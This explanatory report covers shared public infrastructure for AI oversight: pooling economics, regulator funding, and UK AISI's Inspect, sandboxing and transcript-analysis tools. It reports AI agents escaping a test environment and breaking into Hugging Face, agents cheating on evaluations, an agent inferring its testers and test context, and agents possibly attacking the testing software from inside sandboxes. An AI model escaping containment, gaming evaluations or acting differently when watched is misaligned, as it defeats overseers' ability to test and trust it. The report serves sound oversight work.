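# Shared public infrastructure and open tools for overseeing AI

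## What overseers can share, and who supplies it

AI oversight is the work of checking artificial intelligence systems, and the companies that make them, on the public's behalf. Overseers include regulators, government testing institutes, independent auditors and watchdog groups. Each needs software, tests, specialists and computers, which it can build or hire for itself or share with other overseers. Shared resources of this kind are called shared infrastructure, and replacing several separate efforts with one common effort is called pooling. Pooling might narrow the gap between overseers and AI companies, or it might only spread the same few people and the same money more thinly. The outcome depends in large part on what the overseers share and who controls the supply.

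### Who oversees AI

In the European Union, many bodies hold legal powers over AI at once. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires every member state to designate national regulators, called market surveillance authorities, to enforce it, while the AI Office and the AI Board steer its application at EU level, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's guide *Preparing for enforcement* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and can fine them under certain conditions, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

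AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced AI and study how to test it. Their strength is in engineering rather than in forcing companies to cooperate. For example, UK AISI describes its security work with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration.

Independent auditors are private firms and non-profits that examine a system or a company from outside. They also need oversight, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a body that would inspect auditors, investigate their failures and, if necessary, revoke their credentials, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. Watchdogs have the fewest resources. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts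 civil society groups, journalists and lawyers among external auditors, and describes their audits as typically voluntary investigations of systems already in use.

### What the work consists of

AI oversight usually concerns a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit data. To oversee a model, someone has to get access to it, test it, read the results, keep records and act on them.

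Outsiders can have different degrees of access to a model. With the least access, they see only its answers. With more, they also see the probability the model assigned to each possible word, and with more still, its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, rank access on a similar scale and point out that an auditor also needs computing power and data, which in their set-up means the number of queries the auditor may send to the model. Companies resist deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and personal information.

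In 2026, outside investigators got only narrow access to OpenAI after some of its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

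When a company does not give overseers access, they must collect evidence from outside. They ask users to donate their data, or they write scrapers, programs that copy what a website shows. An interviewee at a non-profit news organisation told Ojewale and colleagues that its staff almost always have to build custom scrapers, and that maintaining them is a huge amount of work.

The next task is testing. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with a rule for scoring the result. For example, RealityTest, which UK AISI published in June 2026, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, in five languages and in both text and speech. A scoring rule can be a simple subtraction. The demographic parity gap, a common measure of fairness, is the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a model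 approves 60 per cent of loan applicants in one group and 40 per cent in the other, the gap is 20 percentage points.

Agents are harder to test because they act, so evaluators run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which an agent's actions should not reach outside systems. In April 2026, UK AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform to find out what the agent could learn about its surroundings. In the June 2026 post that released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to building evaluation infrastructure, UK AISI said that researchers also need both a way to manage and audit their calls to model providers and the computing power to host models themselves. It said that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch.

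Interpreting the results takes judgement as well as calculation. Evaluators have to work out why an agent succeeded or failed from its transcript, a log of everything it did during a run. UK AISI's Transect, an open-source tool, helps them follow the agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. The evidence may also be false. In one of the audits that Goyal and colleagues simulate, the developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, so the auditor has to test the evidence before drawing conclusions from it.

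Records let one overseer build on another's work if both use the same names for the same things. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), an open classification of AI risks written by audit practitioners, maps its categories to 18 outside frameworks for this reason. What gets recorded depends partly on law. California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law ties to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face therefore triggered no mandatory report.

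Overseers act in different ways. Regulators can fine, journalists and campaigners can publish, and public buyers can refuse to buy. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) emphasizes that a public institution can measure how an AI system it did not build behaves in the languages and fields that matter locally, and use the score in procurement and policy. Action is the hardest part of oversight to share, because one authority cannot lend another its power to fine, even if both run the same software.

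### The origins of sharing

The idea of sharing this work is only a few years old. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, called on UK regulators to pool their knowledge and resources on AI. According to TIME, the UK and US governments announced the first AI institutes in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit hosted by the UK, to have their own technical capacity to evaluate the newest systems. On 10 May 2024 the UK institute released its evaluation framework, Inspect, for anyone to use. The software runs evaluations, records what happened and scores it. Bodies from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation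 and Science. This report calls it the Network.

### What can be shared

Much of what overseers share is open in some sense, and the kind of openness determines what an overseer can do without asking permission. Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, read, change and pass on the code. One example is Inspect, which the UK government invited others to adapt and build on in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024).

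Models differ in how much of them is public. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but its training data and code may not be public. One example is DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose cyber capabilities UK AISI has evaluated. An overseer can run it on its own machines and inspect its activations without the company's consent, but may be unable to find out what data it was trained on. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or enough documentation to rebuild the data. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, named OLMo and Pythia in the 2024 release as projects that publish all of these, along with snapshots of the model saved during training.

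The table gives one example of each kind of resource that overseers can hold in common.

| Resource | Example | Supplier | Users | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Inspect, an evaluation framework | UK AISI | AI institutes, auditors, researchers, AI companies | Anyone |
| Tests | Inspect Evals, a collection of over 200 evaluations | UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute | The same groups | Anyone |
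| Laboratories | Face recognition testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US government | Auditors; makers of face recognition software | Makers may submit software; anyone may read the published results |
| Experts | PEReN, a data-science team | French state | Ministries and independent regulators | Members only |
| Supervisory tools | AI services that French regulators exchange in a working group | The regulators themselves | Members of the regulators' network | Members only |
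| Public records | AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm | A non-profit group | Auditors, journalists, researchers | Anyone |
| Models | OLMo, a fully open language model | Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit | Researchers and developers | Anyone |
| Computing power | Secure computing for French regulators (under study, not yet running) | The regulators themselves | Regulators with sensitive data | Members only, if it goes ahead |

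Software and tests cost almost nothing to copy, so their suppliers can afford to give them to everyone. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes Inspect Evals as a repository of evaluations contributed by the community, so some of its users are also its suppliers.

The French examples are open only to certain public bodies. The Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) uses only its own resources to give ministries and independent regulators tools, studies and advice on digital platforms. The telecoms regulator Arcep (2026) reports that it ran technical tests with PEReN while preparing a report on generative AI and the open internet. A decree lists the independent authorities that may call on PEReN, and the French government's draft *Decree Amending Decree No 2022-603 of 21 April 2022* would revise its terms. A looser arrangement links nine French authorities, including the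 competition, financial markets and data protection regulators. Arcep's *Biannual meeting of independent and public administrative authorities* (2026) reports that their working group has met every quarter since 2024 to share AI services and examples of their use, and is examining how far some authorities could pool secure infrastructure for AI applications that contain sensitive data. Sensitive data probably explains much of why access is restricted, because regulators hold other people's confidential information and cannot put it on a system that anyone can use.

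Governments and non-profits supply every example in the table, but companies also build oversight tools. Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 tools used or intended for auditing AI. For-profit companies had built 75 per cent of the tools through which a model's operator gives outsiders controlled access to the model or its data, compared with 19 per cent of the 42 tools with which auditors gather data independently. The first percentage is based on only about a dozen tools, and the collection stops in September 2023 and consists mostly of English-language tools from Western organisations. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, and it creates a problem for auditors because the company that supplies the access also sets the terms. Auditors often have to disclose in advance what they mean to investigate, and interviewees complained of steep new charges for access to Reddit's and Twitter's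 data.

### Tools for overseers and services for developers

Governments also pay for services that help companies build and sell AI. These services are described in many of the same terms as oversight (testing, trust, sandboxes), and several schemes that look like oversight infrastructure mainly serve developers.

The word "sandbox" causes the most confusion. It can mean an isolated environment for an agent, but a regulatory sandbox is a supervised product trial in which a regulator advises the people building the product. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), from the French data protection authority, has a chapter on regulating AI and supporting innovation that covers both a regulatory sandbox on AI and public services and PANAME, a partnership for auditing the confidentiality of AI models. Both may be worth funding, but only PANAME involves auditing.

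Catalogues also mix tools for overseers with tools for people who make and use AI. The stated purpose of the OECD catalogue that lists *Inspect* is to "help AI actors develop and use trustworthy AI systems", so overseers who browse it are using a list drawn up with makers and users of AI in mind. Ojewale and colleagues' 390 audit tools likewise include 41 checklists and other self-assessment aids meant for developers and researchers examining their own work.

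From 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act's *Article 84* obliges the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to support overseers. These structures must give independent technical or scientific advice at the request of the Commission, the AI Board or the market surveillance authorities; developers are not listed among those who can request it. According to the accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*, the purpose is to support enforcement and reinforce the capacities of the member states.

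Any scheme can reasonably be classified by who may request a test and who receives the result. In a service for developers, the company submits its own product and receives the findings. It may well fix a fault before launch, which is good for the public, but overseers may never learn that the fault existed.

Regulators and the companies they oversee can share some resources without much harm. The UK government offered Inspect to start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments, and a company's use of the software does not limit a regulator's. Laboratories and expert teams have limited hours, however, so a shared laboratory that spends a week on a company's product cannot spend that week on a regulator's case.

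## Deciding what to pool

Few overseers can afford to build everything they need, and sharing can save them money. But it also creates work, because someone has to adapt the common tool to each office, settle disagreements and decide whose case goes first. Whether the savings justify the extra work depends on the resource.

### The size of the gap

Even the best-funded AI institute has a modest budget. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, calls UK AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models. It reports that the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not state how many years the money must cover.

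US CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had earlier proposed an amendment for that sum, but withdrew it because he could not yet say exactly what the centre would need.

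Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times US CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Mint's figure implies a wider funding gap, because £66 million is between eight and nine times $10 million at about $1.30 to the pound. The two publications may be counting different budget lines. By either estimate, the US, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, spends far less on its institute than the UK does.

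The gap between overseers and companies is clearest in hiring. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted US CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the UK and US institutes, along with independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, lack the resources to keep up with the development of the most advanced models.

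National regulators face the same shortage on a smaller scale. France has designated at least 16 authorities to enforce the AI Act, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026). If each hired two test engineers, France would need at least 32. Instead, the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) plans to provide evaluation tools for all of these regulators, one of eleven projects in its 2026–2027 roadmap.

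### When a shared tool saves money

Economists call software non-rival because one person can use it without leaving less for others, whereas expert time is rival. A secret test falls in between, because its questions are easy to copy but each additional person who sees them makes a leak more likely.

The saving from a shared tool depends on five quantities. Let n be the number of overseers that need the tool, F the cost of building it and m the cost of its upkeep. Let a be each user's cost of adapting a common version, and c the total cost of coordination, such as meetings and joint decisions. The total costs are then:

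- Separate builds: n(F + m)
- One shared build: F + m + na + c

Sharing is cheaper when (n − 1)(F + m) is greater than na + c, meaning that the builds the group avoids would cost more than the adapting and coordinating it takes on. UK AISI has observed that every serious evaluation team develops its supporting infrastructure from scratch, which suggests that overseers are now paying F many times over.

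Here is an example with invented figures. Six regulators need a tool that takes 20 months of staff time to build and 10 months to maintain over its life. Each regulator would spend 4 months adapting a shared version, and coordination would take 30 months in total. Building and maintaining six separate tools would take 180 months, while sharing one would take 84. But if each regulator works in its own language and under its own law, adaptation might take 20 months instead of 4. Sharing would then also take 180 months and save no staff time.

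Coordination can also grow faster than membership. Six regulators form 15 pairs, so 30 months of coordination is two months per pair. If every pair in a larger group also needs two months, and adaptation stays at four months per member, the saving from sharing a tool peaks at 13 or 14 members and then shrinks. At 26 members, the shared tool takes 784 months and separate tools take 780. A group can avoid most of this extra coordination by giving one maintainer the authority to decide, because a new member then deals with one body instead of all the other members.

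These sums leave out the burden on the companies being tested. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, by the security company Irregular, summarises a paper co-written by Irregular's chief executive on when a regulator may reasonably require an evaluation. The burdens it counts include computing power, development effort and disruption to the tested company's infrastructure. If six overseers each demand their own version of a test, the tested company bears those burdens six times, and the later versions may reveal little new. A shared test is therefore easier to justify.

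### Who pays for it

A tool may go unbuilt even if it would save the group money. In the illustrative case, a regulator spends 30 months building the tool alone, but only 4 months adapting it if someone else publishes it first. Suppose the tool is worth 25 months of staff time to each regulator. None would build it alone, even though the six together would gain 150 months of value from 84 months of work. Split equally, that work would take each regulator 14 months, but if the tool is open to anyone, a regulator can free-ride by refusing to contribute and downloading it anyway.

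The usual remedy is public funding. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the infrastructure for evaluating advanced AI as a public good, on a par with the US standards system run by NIST, and that the law should insulate it from the interests of the companies being evaluated. This would settle who pays within one country, but governments can also free-ride on each other.

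An organisation may build a tool even when others will free-ride on it. UK AISI needed Inspect for its own evaluations, so it had a reason to build the evaluation framework even if no other user contributed. Other overseers got it for free, but they depend on UK AISI's priorities and on a maintenance budget they do not control.

An expert team can turn away bodies that have not paid, so free-riding is less of a threat to it, but it is prone to overuse. A member that has paid a flat annual fee has an incentive to send in as many cases as it can, which makes the other members wait longer.

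### Queues for experts

Pooling staff can shorten waits because no specialist sits idle while a colleague elsewhere has a backlog. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows by how much. Assume that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, that handling times also vary at random (technically, that they follow an exponential distribution), and that any specialist can take any case. Let ρ be the fraction of the time that each specialist is busy. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion, measured in average handling times, is:

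- One specialist working alone: 1 / (1 − ρ)
- Two specialists with a common queue: 1 / (1 − ρ²)

If each specialist is busy 80 per cent of the time, a case takes on average 5 times as long as the work itself with separate one-person teams, and about 2.8 times as long with a pooled team of two. If an average case needs a week of work, pooling cuts the average time regulators wait for an answer from five weeks to less than three, with the same staff and workload.

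Joint sign-off can cancel this gain. Suppose that both specialists' home organisations must approve each result, which makes handling longer by a fraction d. Each specialist is then busy for 0.8(1 + d) of the time, and the average time per case, in the original handling times, becomes:

- (1 + d) / (1 − [0.8(1 + d)]²)

If handling takes 10 per cent longer, the specialists are busy 88 per cent of the time and a case takes about 4.9 handling times to complete, almost as long as with separate teams. If handling takes 25 per cent longer, they are busy all the time and the queue grows without limit.

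The same delay matters less when the team is less busy. If the specialists are busy only half the time, a case takes 2 handling times with separate teams and 1.3 with a pooled one. A 10 per cent delay raises the pooled figure to about 1.6, still below the 2 for separate teams. Overseers short of experts are unlikely to have that much slack, so for them the rules for approving work matter about as much as the decision to pool.

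The specialists must also be able to cover for each other. If one knows only chemistry and the other only computer security, they still have two separate queues even if they share an inbox.

### When everyone asks at once

The formulas hold only when cases arrive independently. In AI oversight, cases often arrive together, because the release of a powerful new model gives every overseer a reason to ask about it in the same week.

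If six regulators each send a request on the same morning, and each request takes one specialist a day, six specialists will finish by evening whether or not they are pooled, because none of them is idle. If governments had used pooling to justify employing only three, half the regulators would wait until the second day. A pooled team therefore needs enough staff for its busiest weeks, which reduces the saving.

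Pooling does help in such a week if the regulators have the same question. If all six want to know whether a model can break into computer networks, they can all use one good test. UK AISI and US CAISI did this in July 2026, when they jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3. A banking regulator and a medical regulator are more likely to need different tests of the same model, but they can still share the software that runs those tests and prepare it in a quieter month.

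### Priorities when resources are scarce

When requests exceed capacity, someone has to decide which tests to run. INESIA's 2026 paper *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* deals with limits on time, computing power, access and expertise. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which summarises the paper, evaluators should first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then run lightweight tests to see whether there is a signal worth pursuing in more depth, and state the limitations clearly in their report.

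A shared team could use the same advice to prioritize requests. A regulator that must decide next week whether to order a product off the market would go ahead of one gathering background information. If no possible result would change what a regulator does, its request can wait.

There is some evidence that tests using little computing power can be informative. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a 2024 study in which Perlitz and colleagues examined HELM, a large collection of tests for language models. They found that they could cut the computing power by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, runs low-compute tests first and uses more computing power only for the top candidates.

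But ranking models is easier than establishing that a model cannot do something dangerous. UK AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need large token budgets (limits on how much text a model may process and produce) to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. A model may fail at an attack only because its budget is too small. The evaluator would see no signal and stop testing, so for dangerous capabilities, INESIA's advice is safest when the light test still gives the model a realistic chance to succeed.

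The Network has not settled how far evaluators may economise. *Best Practice* (2026), NAAIMES's guidance for outside evaluators, tells them to balance statistical power against their budget when they choose the number of questions and repeat runs, but leaves open whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice. But a February 2026 UK AISI post about the Network's meeting says that evaluators should carry out quality assurance, for example by analysing transcripts, even when resources are limited.

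Evaluators can save resources without weakening a test by not repeating it once the result is clear. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop ends an evaluation where the estimates are precise or stable enough and continues it where they are still uncertain.

### The case for separate capacity

There are good reasons to think that some duplicate tools are worth paying for, even though five out of six separate tools would be unnecessary under the cost model.

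The most serious is political, because an overseer that relies on another country's institute also relies on that country's government. According to Transformer, the White House removed US CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days into his tenure, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre, apparently now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the centre has no permanent leader. A foreign regulator that had closed its own testing team and relied on the centre's reports would have lost them in June, without any say in the decision. Partnership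 gives some protection, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on UK AISI's website the following month.

Having its own capacity also helps an overseer get access. Bruno Sportisse, head of the French computer science institute Inria, argues in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* that developers become interested in talking to evaluators who have their own test benches. In his view, companies share the information evaluators need, such as a model's weights, with people whose technical work they respect. A regulator that only receives other people's results has little to offer in conversations with developers.

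A second team may also catch what the first one misses, while errors in a shared test affect everyone who uses it. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on several 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by US CAISI. This is weak evidence about the US team's quality, since it may have found problems that nobody made public. Still, if the UK had relied on the US centre for all its testing, some of those vulnerabilities might have been missed.

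Finally, a regulator has to defend its decisions. If a company challenges a fine in court, the regulator has to explain why the test was suitable and what the score means, and staff who have never run an evaluation will find that difficult.

Together these arguments make a strong case for several capable centres under different governments. France and Germany seem to have reached that conclusion. In July 2026 they agreed to coordinate their evaluation bodies and strengthen the expertise of the EU's AI Office. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) says they want a European capacity before they leave the job to private laboratories or foreign authorities, but notes that their declaration doesn't specify any projects or funding.

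The arguments offer much weaker support for keeping dozens of tiny teams. A regulator with one specialist loses its independent capacity if that specialist resigns. It would probably do better to share most of its tools and keep enough staff to choose the tests and interpret the results. In a report on AI in public administration, the French social affairs inspectorate (IGAS, 2026) recommends a similar split, in which public bodies pool graphics processors, hosting and tools for support functions but leave specialised uses to the bodies that need them.

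### A checklist for pooling

The questions below apply to any resource an overseer is thinking of sharing. The question about losing the supplier deserves the most weight, because a wrong answer could leave a regulator unable to do its job.

| Question | Good sign for pooling | Reason to keep separate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Does one member's use leave less for the others? | No, as with software | Yes, and the members cannot agree whose case goes first |
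| How much must each member adapt? | Far less than it would cost to build its own | Almost as much as it would cost to build its own |
| When do members need it? | At different times, or all for the same test | All at once, for different tests |
| Can the shared staff cover for each other and finish a case without joint sign-off? | Yes | No, and they are already busy most of the time |
| Who pays? | A committed funder, or members with binding contributions | Everyone is waiting for someone else |
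| What happens if the supplier stops publishing or changes its terms? | Members have a copy and can maintain it | Members are left with nothing |
| Would anyone notice a mistake? | Yes, a second team tests the same thing in another way | No, every member relies on the same result |
| What do members have to accept in common? | The evidence | The final decision, although their laws differ |

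## Building an open evaluation framework

Software is the easiest resource for overseers to pool. UK AISI released its evaluation framework, Inspect, in 2024 and has since added tools for isolating agents and reading their transcripts. *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) gives the lead engineer's reasons for releasing it openly: outsiders can check the institute's methods and improve the software. Because the code is open, other overseers could maintain their own version if UK AISI stopped. But an institute still has to provide the computers, staff and security for serious tests.

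### One evaluation from start to finish

Inspect's documentation demonstrates the framework with a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a person can tell that someone else holds a false belief. The evaluation takes fewer than 20 lines of code and consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is a table of questions and target answers. In one question, Jackson and Chloe enter a hall, Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry. The model has to state where the boots were at the beginning, and the target is "bathtub".

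The solver is the procedure that takes the model from the question to a final answer. The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. The example also prompts the model to reason step by step and then to criticise its own answer. These extra prompts can change the score, so two evaluators who use the same questions with different solvers are running different tests.

The scorer compares the final answer with the target. The example uses a language model as the grader because a search for the target word, "bathtub", would also pass wrong answers that contain it, such as "in the pantry, not the bathtub".

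Graders make mistakes too, and a total score can hide them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader fails 5 per cent of right answers and passes 10 per cent of wrong ones. The grader misgrades seven answers, but the total it awards is 57 + 4 = 61, which is nearly correct. If a weaker model answers only 20 questions correctly, the same grader awards 19 + 8 = 27 points, which makes the model look considerably better than it is. Inspect logs every evaluation to a file, and its viewer shows individual questions as well as the summary, so someone can regrade the answers later.

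The checker should also look at the questions, because someone who has only the score can't spot problems with them. The documentation includes two of the questions, and neither requires the model to recognise a false belief. The question about the boots tests memory, and the other asks where Hannah will look for a sweater she moved herself. Such questions are useful as controls, but a high score on them alone would not show that a model understands false beliefs.

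An overseer can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting in the command. Inspect can also run models on the overseer's own machines.

Testing an agent requires tools, and usually a sandbox. A regulator might want to know, for example, whether an agent can audit a lender. The evaluator puts a file of 1,000 loan decisions in a sandbox and asks the model for the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants. The evaluator already knows that the gap is 20 percentage points. The model cannot open the file itself, so it generates a command to run a short program. Inspect sends the command to the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which can then generate another command or give its answer.

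| Part | In the loan example | What a later checker needs from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The request and the target, 20 percentage points | The exact wording, and how the evaluator calculated the target |
| Solver | A loop that lets the model run commands until it answers | The prompts, the number of attempts allowed, and any limits on time or text |
| Tools | A tool that runs Python code | Every command the model requested and every output it received |
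| Sandbox | An isolated environment with the loan file and no internet connection | The files, software and network access available to the agent |
| Scorer | A comparison of two numbers | The scoring rule, and the identity and instructions of any grading model |
| Log | The whole run, in order | The versions of the model and the software |

An agent can give a correct answer without doing the work. If the evaluator had left a file of answers in the sandbox, the agent could have copied the answer, and only the record of its commands would show this. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

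Inspect changes quickly. Its package page, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai* (2026), lists ten releases in September 2026 and still labels the software "beta", meaning in use but unfinished. A regulator that wants to defend a result a year later should therefore keep a copy of the version that produced it.

### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

One person can run the Sally-Anne example on a laptop, but testing models from several companies for dangerous capabilities takes much more equipment and organisation. The Engineering Playbook of June 2026 divides this work into five layers. UK AISI's release post does not give the cost of each layer, but the kind of expense a new institute would face is fairly clear.

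Inspect is the evaluation framework. The software is free, and a new institute mainly needs staff time to learn it and write good tests. The institute can start with the ready-made tests in the Inspect Evals collection.

**Isolate** covers the sandboxes. UK AISI has also published this software, but an institute needs machines to run it and engineers who can configure it. A mistake in this layer can harm people outside the institute.

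**Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call over the internet. It lets the institute audit those calls and control spending, which can grow quickly. One long research task can generate 13 million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, one run would cost $260 and a hundred runs would cost $26,000, excluding the charge for text the model reads.

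**Run** is the platform where researchers work. It includes machines, data and computing power, and a way to turn an experiment into a working application. An institute has to keep paying for this layer because someone must manage accounts, install updates and protect confidential data.

**Scale** is for hosting the largest open-weight models, and it needs the most hardware. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it requires 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing questions takes more memory. An institute that cannot buy such hardware may be able to use a public supercomputer.

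Inspect and the sandboxing software are available as code. UK AISI says the Playbook links to open-source code for the stack "where it exists", so other parts come only as descriptions. A new institute has to build those parts itself or find them elsewhere. One possible source is METR, an independent evaluator, which has built an open-source platform for running Inspect evaluations on cloud computers.

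UK AISI spent two years building its stack, which gives some idea of the effort that sharing could save. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, shortly after releasing Inspect, and now has about 100 employees, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A regulator with five engineers could not repeat this work, but it could adopt individual components, which the Playbook allows.

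### Isolating agents

Commands that come from an agent are risky to run because nobody can predict all of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, explains that existing sandboxes were too limited for its tests. Some ran Python code securely, for example, but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The institute therefore wrote three plugins for Inspect:

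- **Docker Compose** sets up containers, which are isolated environments that share the core of the host computer's operating system. It is the easiest to start with.
- **Kubernetes** manages more complex groups of containers and starts or stops them as demand changes.
- **Proxmox** runs virtual machines, which imitate whole computers and have their own operating systems. They provide stronger isolation for high-risk tests.

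In all three, the model and Inspect stay outside the sandbox, and only the agent's commands run inside it. This keeps the agent away from the software testing it, though UK AISI warns that a future agent might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

The institute also published a protocol for choosing how much isolation a test needs. It treats isolation as three separate decisions: which tools the agent may use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and which outside systems the agent can reach over the network. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. An agent in a well-built virtual machine with an open internet connection cannot easily damage the evaluator's computers, but it can still affect other computers on the internet.

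A sandbox can also leak information. In UK AISI's test of OpenClaw, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, even though the institute had taken countermeasures beforehand. An agent that learns this much may realise it is being tested and behave differently, which would make the score a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

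### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators usually report an agent's average pass rate, the fraction of attempts in which it succeeded. Behind these pass rates are thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages, in the case of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. US CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* says that reading every transcript for signs of cheating was infeasible, so the centre used Inspect to build a system in which language models do much of the reading.

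UK AISI and the software group Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, built Inspect Scout for this purpose. Its basic unit is a scanner, a function that searches part of a transcript and returns a result. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes one scanner that finds refusals and another that finds attempts to use an unavailable tool. Refusals and failed tool attempts can both cause a low score that has nothing to do with the model's ability. A third scanner looks for evidence that the model identified the situation as a test.

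The recommended procedure has seven steps. Evaluators define what they want to know, organise the transcripts, read some of them by hand, narrow the question to something they can look for in the text, design a scanner, check it against human judgement and use the results.

Checking the scanner is an overseer's most important step. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts for cheating, and human readers confirm 40. The scanner may also have missed some cases. If the readers check a random 95 of the 950 unflagged transcripts and find two more cases of cheating, there are probably about 20 among all 950. The scanner would then have found only 40 of about 60 cases. This estimate is rough because it depends on two transcripts, but without the extra reading the evaluators couldn't estimate how many cases the scanner missed.

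Scout also accepts records from other software, including LangSmith and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. An overseer could therefore use it on a company's records if the company hands them over.

Scout works well for asking the same question of thousands of transcripts, whereas Transect, released in October 2026, helps a reviewer follow one very long agent run. It puts everything the agent did on a common timeline (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). Some scanners copy recorded facts, such as how many tokens the agent used at each turn or when a human operator sent it a message. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing, with categories the evaluator has defined for that kind of test. Each label links to the passage it describes.

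In the paper's example, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 received a brief drawn from an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to produce its own finished manuscript. The main agent called tools 554 times and delegated work to other agents 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them in the delegated work, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's output would have missed most of what happened. Transect's labels showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to develop hypotheses, a weakness that a polished manuscript could easily hide.

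This is a demonstration by Transect's makers on a single run, and the labels need careful interpretation. Transect classifies delegated agents by their instructions, which may differ from what the agents did. Rerunning the judging models may also produce different labels, so Transect stores the original judgements and the identity of the models that made them. Another overseer can then examine the same evidence without paying for new model calls.

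Pilditch and colleagues also warn that agreement between judges does not show that they are right. If three judges are each correct 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is correct about 90 per cent of the time. But if all three misread the same passages in the same way, the vote is correct only 80 per cent of the time, even though the judges always agree. Models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, so an overseer still needs human experts to check a sample.

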